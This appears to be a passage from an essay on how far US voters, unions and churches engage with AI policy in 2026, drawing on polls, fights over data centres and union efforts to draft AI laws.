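A Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 found that 91 per cent of Americans considered AI guardrails important and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). Gallup found that 27 per cent of US workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026).

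Far fewer people base their vote on AI. In an AP-NORC poll that October, which let respondents name several issues, 35 per cent named AI among the most important for their vote, compared with 85 per cent for the economy and 64 per cent for the war with Iran. When voters had to choose one issue in Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), only 2 per cent chose AI, and another 2 per cent put it second. The same month, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to say in their own words which single issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss, and fewer than 4 per cent named AI.

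Interest may have grown between July and October, but most of the gap between 35 and 2 per cent probably comes from differences between the questions. A voter can care about five issues but has only one vote. Politicians need to know how many people would abandon a candidate over AI, and the lower figure is a better guide to that.

*The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), by Punchbowl News, found that in April 6 per cent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93 per cent expected inflation to be. An office that holds this view can praise AI safety in a speech but spend its time on other issues. Neither party has much to lose on AI yet, since 51 per cent of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither on AI policy.

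Campaigners have had more success when they fought the construction of data centres. Opposition to data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent during 2026 in Annenberg polling, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their area, and that 48 per cent of all Americans were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

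These votes give residents power, because a company cannot build without land, water and permits. If enough places refuse, the industry will find it harder to get the computing capacity it needs for larger models. But most residents objected to noise, water use and electricity bills, and a company can satisfy them by building elsewhere or paying for its own power station. A campaign that wins on those grounds may have trouble keeping its supporters interested in how laboratories test their models.

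### Members and other duties

The organisations that might keep watching AI have lost members. About one in ten American employees belonged to a union in 2025, down from one in five in 1983. The AFL-CIO has grown recently, but largely because the service employees' union, with nearly two million members, rejoined it in January 2025. This gave the federation more money and influence but did not increase the total number of union members.

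Churches have shrunk as well. Between 2007 and 2023–24, the share of American adults who called themselves Christian fell from 78 to 62 per cent, and the share with no religious affiliation rose from 16 to 29 per cent, according to Pew's large surveys. But the decline has slowed since about 2020, and the Catholic Church is still growing worldwide. Affiliation figures also overstate how many people a church can mobilise, since many people who claim an affiliation rarely attend.

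Smaller membership means less income and fewer volunteers, and work on AI competes with other duties for both. In June 2026 the AFL-CIO planned to put 50,000 "election protectors" in the field for the midterms (Gruenberg, 2026, *Labor jumps full force into 2026 election battles*). An organiser who spends the autumn at polling stations has little time to read draft safety standards. A bishop must similarly choose between working on AI and dealing with a shortage of priests or a school about to close. Unions and churches have reason to put these duties first, because members joined for them and would notice if the work stopped.

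Sharing specialists is cheaper than having every union hire its own. Britain's national union federation, the Trades Union Congress, set up an AI taskforce in 2023 with lawyers, academics and technology experts. In April 2024 it published a complete draft bill on AI at work, with rights to an explanation and a human review of important decisions. The government did not adopt it, and the large employment law that Parliament passed in December 2025 left those proposals out. The unions had the expertise to draft a bill, but they had not made it a condition of their support, as California's unions later did with their own bill.

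The AFL-CIO Tech Institute could do similar work in the United States. But the federation has also accepted help from the industry, forming a partnership with Microsoft in December 2023 that included sessions to teach union leaders about AI. Microsoft knows the technology well, but a union that learns about AI mainly from a supplier may not hear about the questions the supplier would rather avoid.

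### Constant engagement or good timing?

Some people who study protest would put less effort into following every development. Decisions tend to come in short bursts, when a contract expires, a bill reaches a vote or an accident makes the news. On this view, a group with few staff should prepare its demands, wait for such a moment and then commit all its resources. The Hollywood strikes worked this way, because the unions had the most power when their contracts ran out.

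*Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence and written by a member of Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, lists five things a movement needs: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a persuasive story, resources, and a political system open to change. It argues that a disaster seldom creates a movement but can greatly strengthen one that already exists. This implies that somebody has to keep working even when the issue gets little attention. Greta Thunberg's solitary protest in 2018 grew into a worldwide school strike partly because climate campaigners had spent decades preparing the ground.

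One of the essay's examples also shows that a quick victory may not last. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, which it could do without asking the employees because the promise was only company policy.

Laws can also weaken after they pass. In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on AI in the private sector, aimed at discrimination. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to the end of June, and Faveri and colleagues describe a task force reworking it with advice from businesses and consumer groups. Consumer groups that had turned to other issues after the 2024 vote would have missed the discussions about what the law should require.

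In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) argue that commitments are not enough without monitoring, oversight and ways for people to seek redress. Their index therefore scores what governments do as well as what they promise, and separately measures whether civil society groups have a formal role in AI policy. A formal role can help these groups stay engaged after news coverage stops, because a committee with regular meetings continues to meet.

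Timing probably matters more than steady attention when an organisation is trying to win a rule, and less when it is trying to keep one. Two or three specialists can supply that attention by reading the drafts, checking whether companies comply and warning everyone else when a decision is coming. But they will be of little use if the organisation cannot then persuade its members to strike, vote or turn up.
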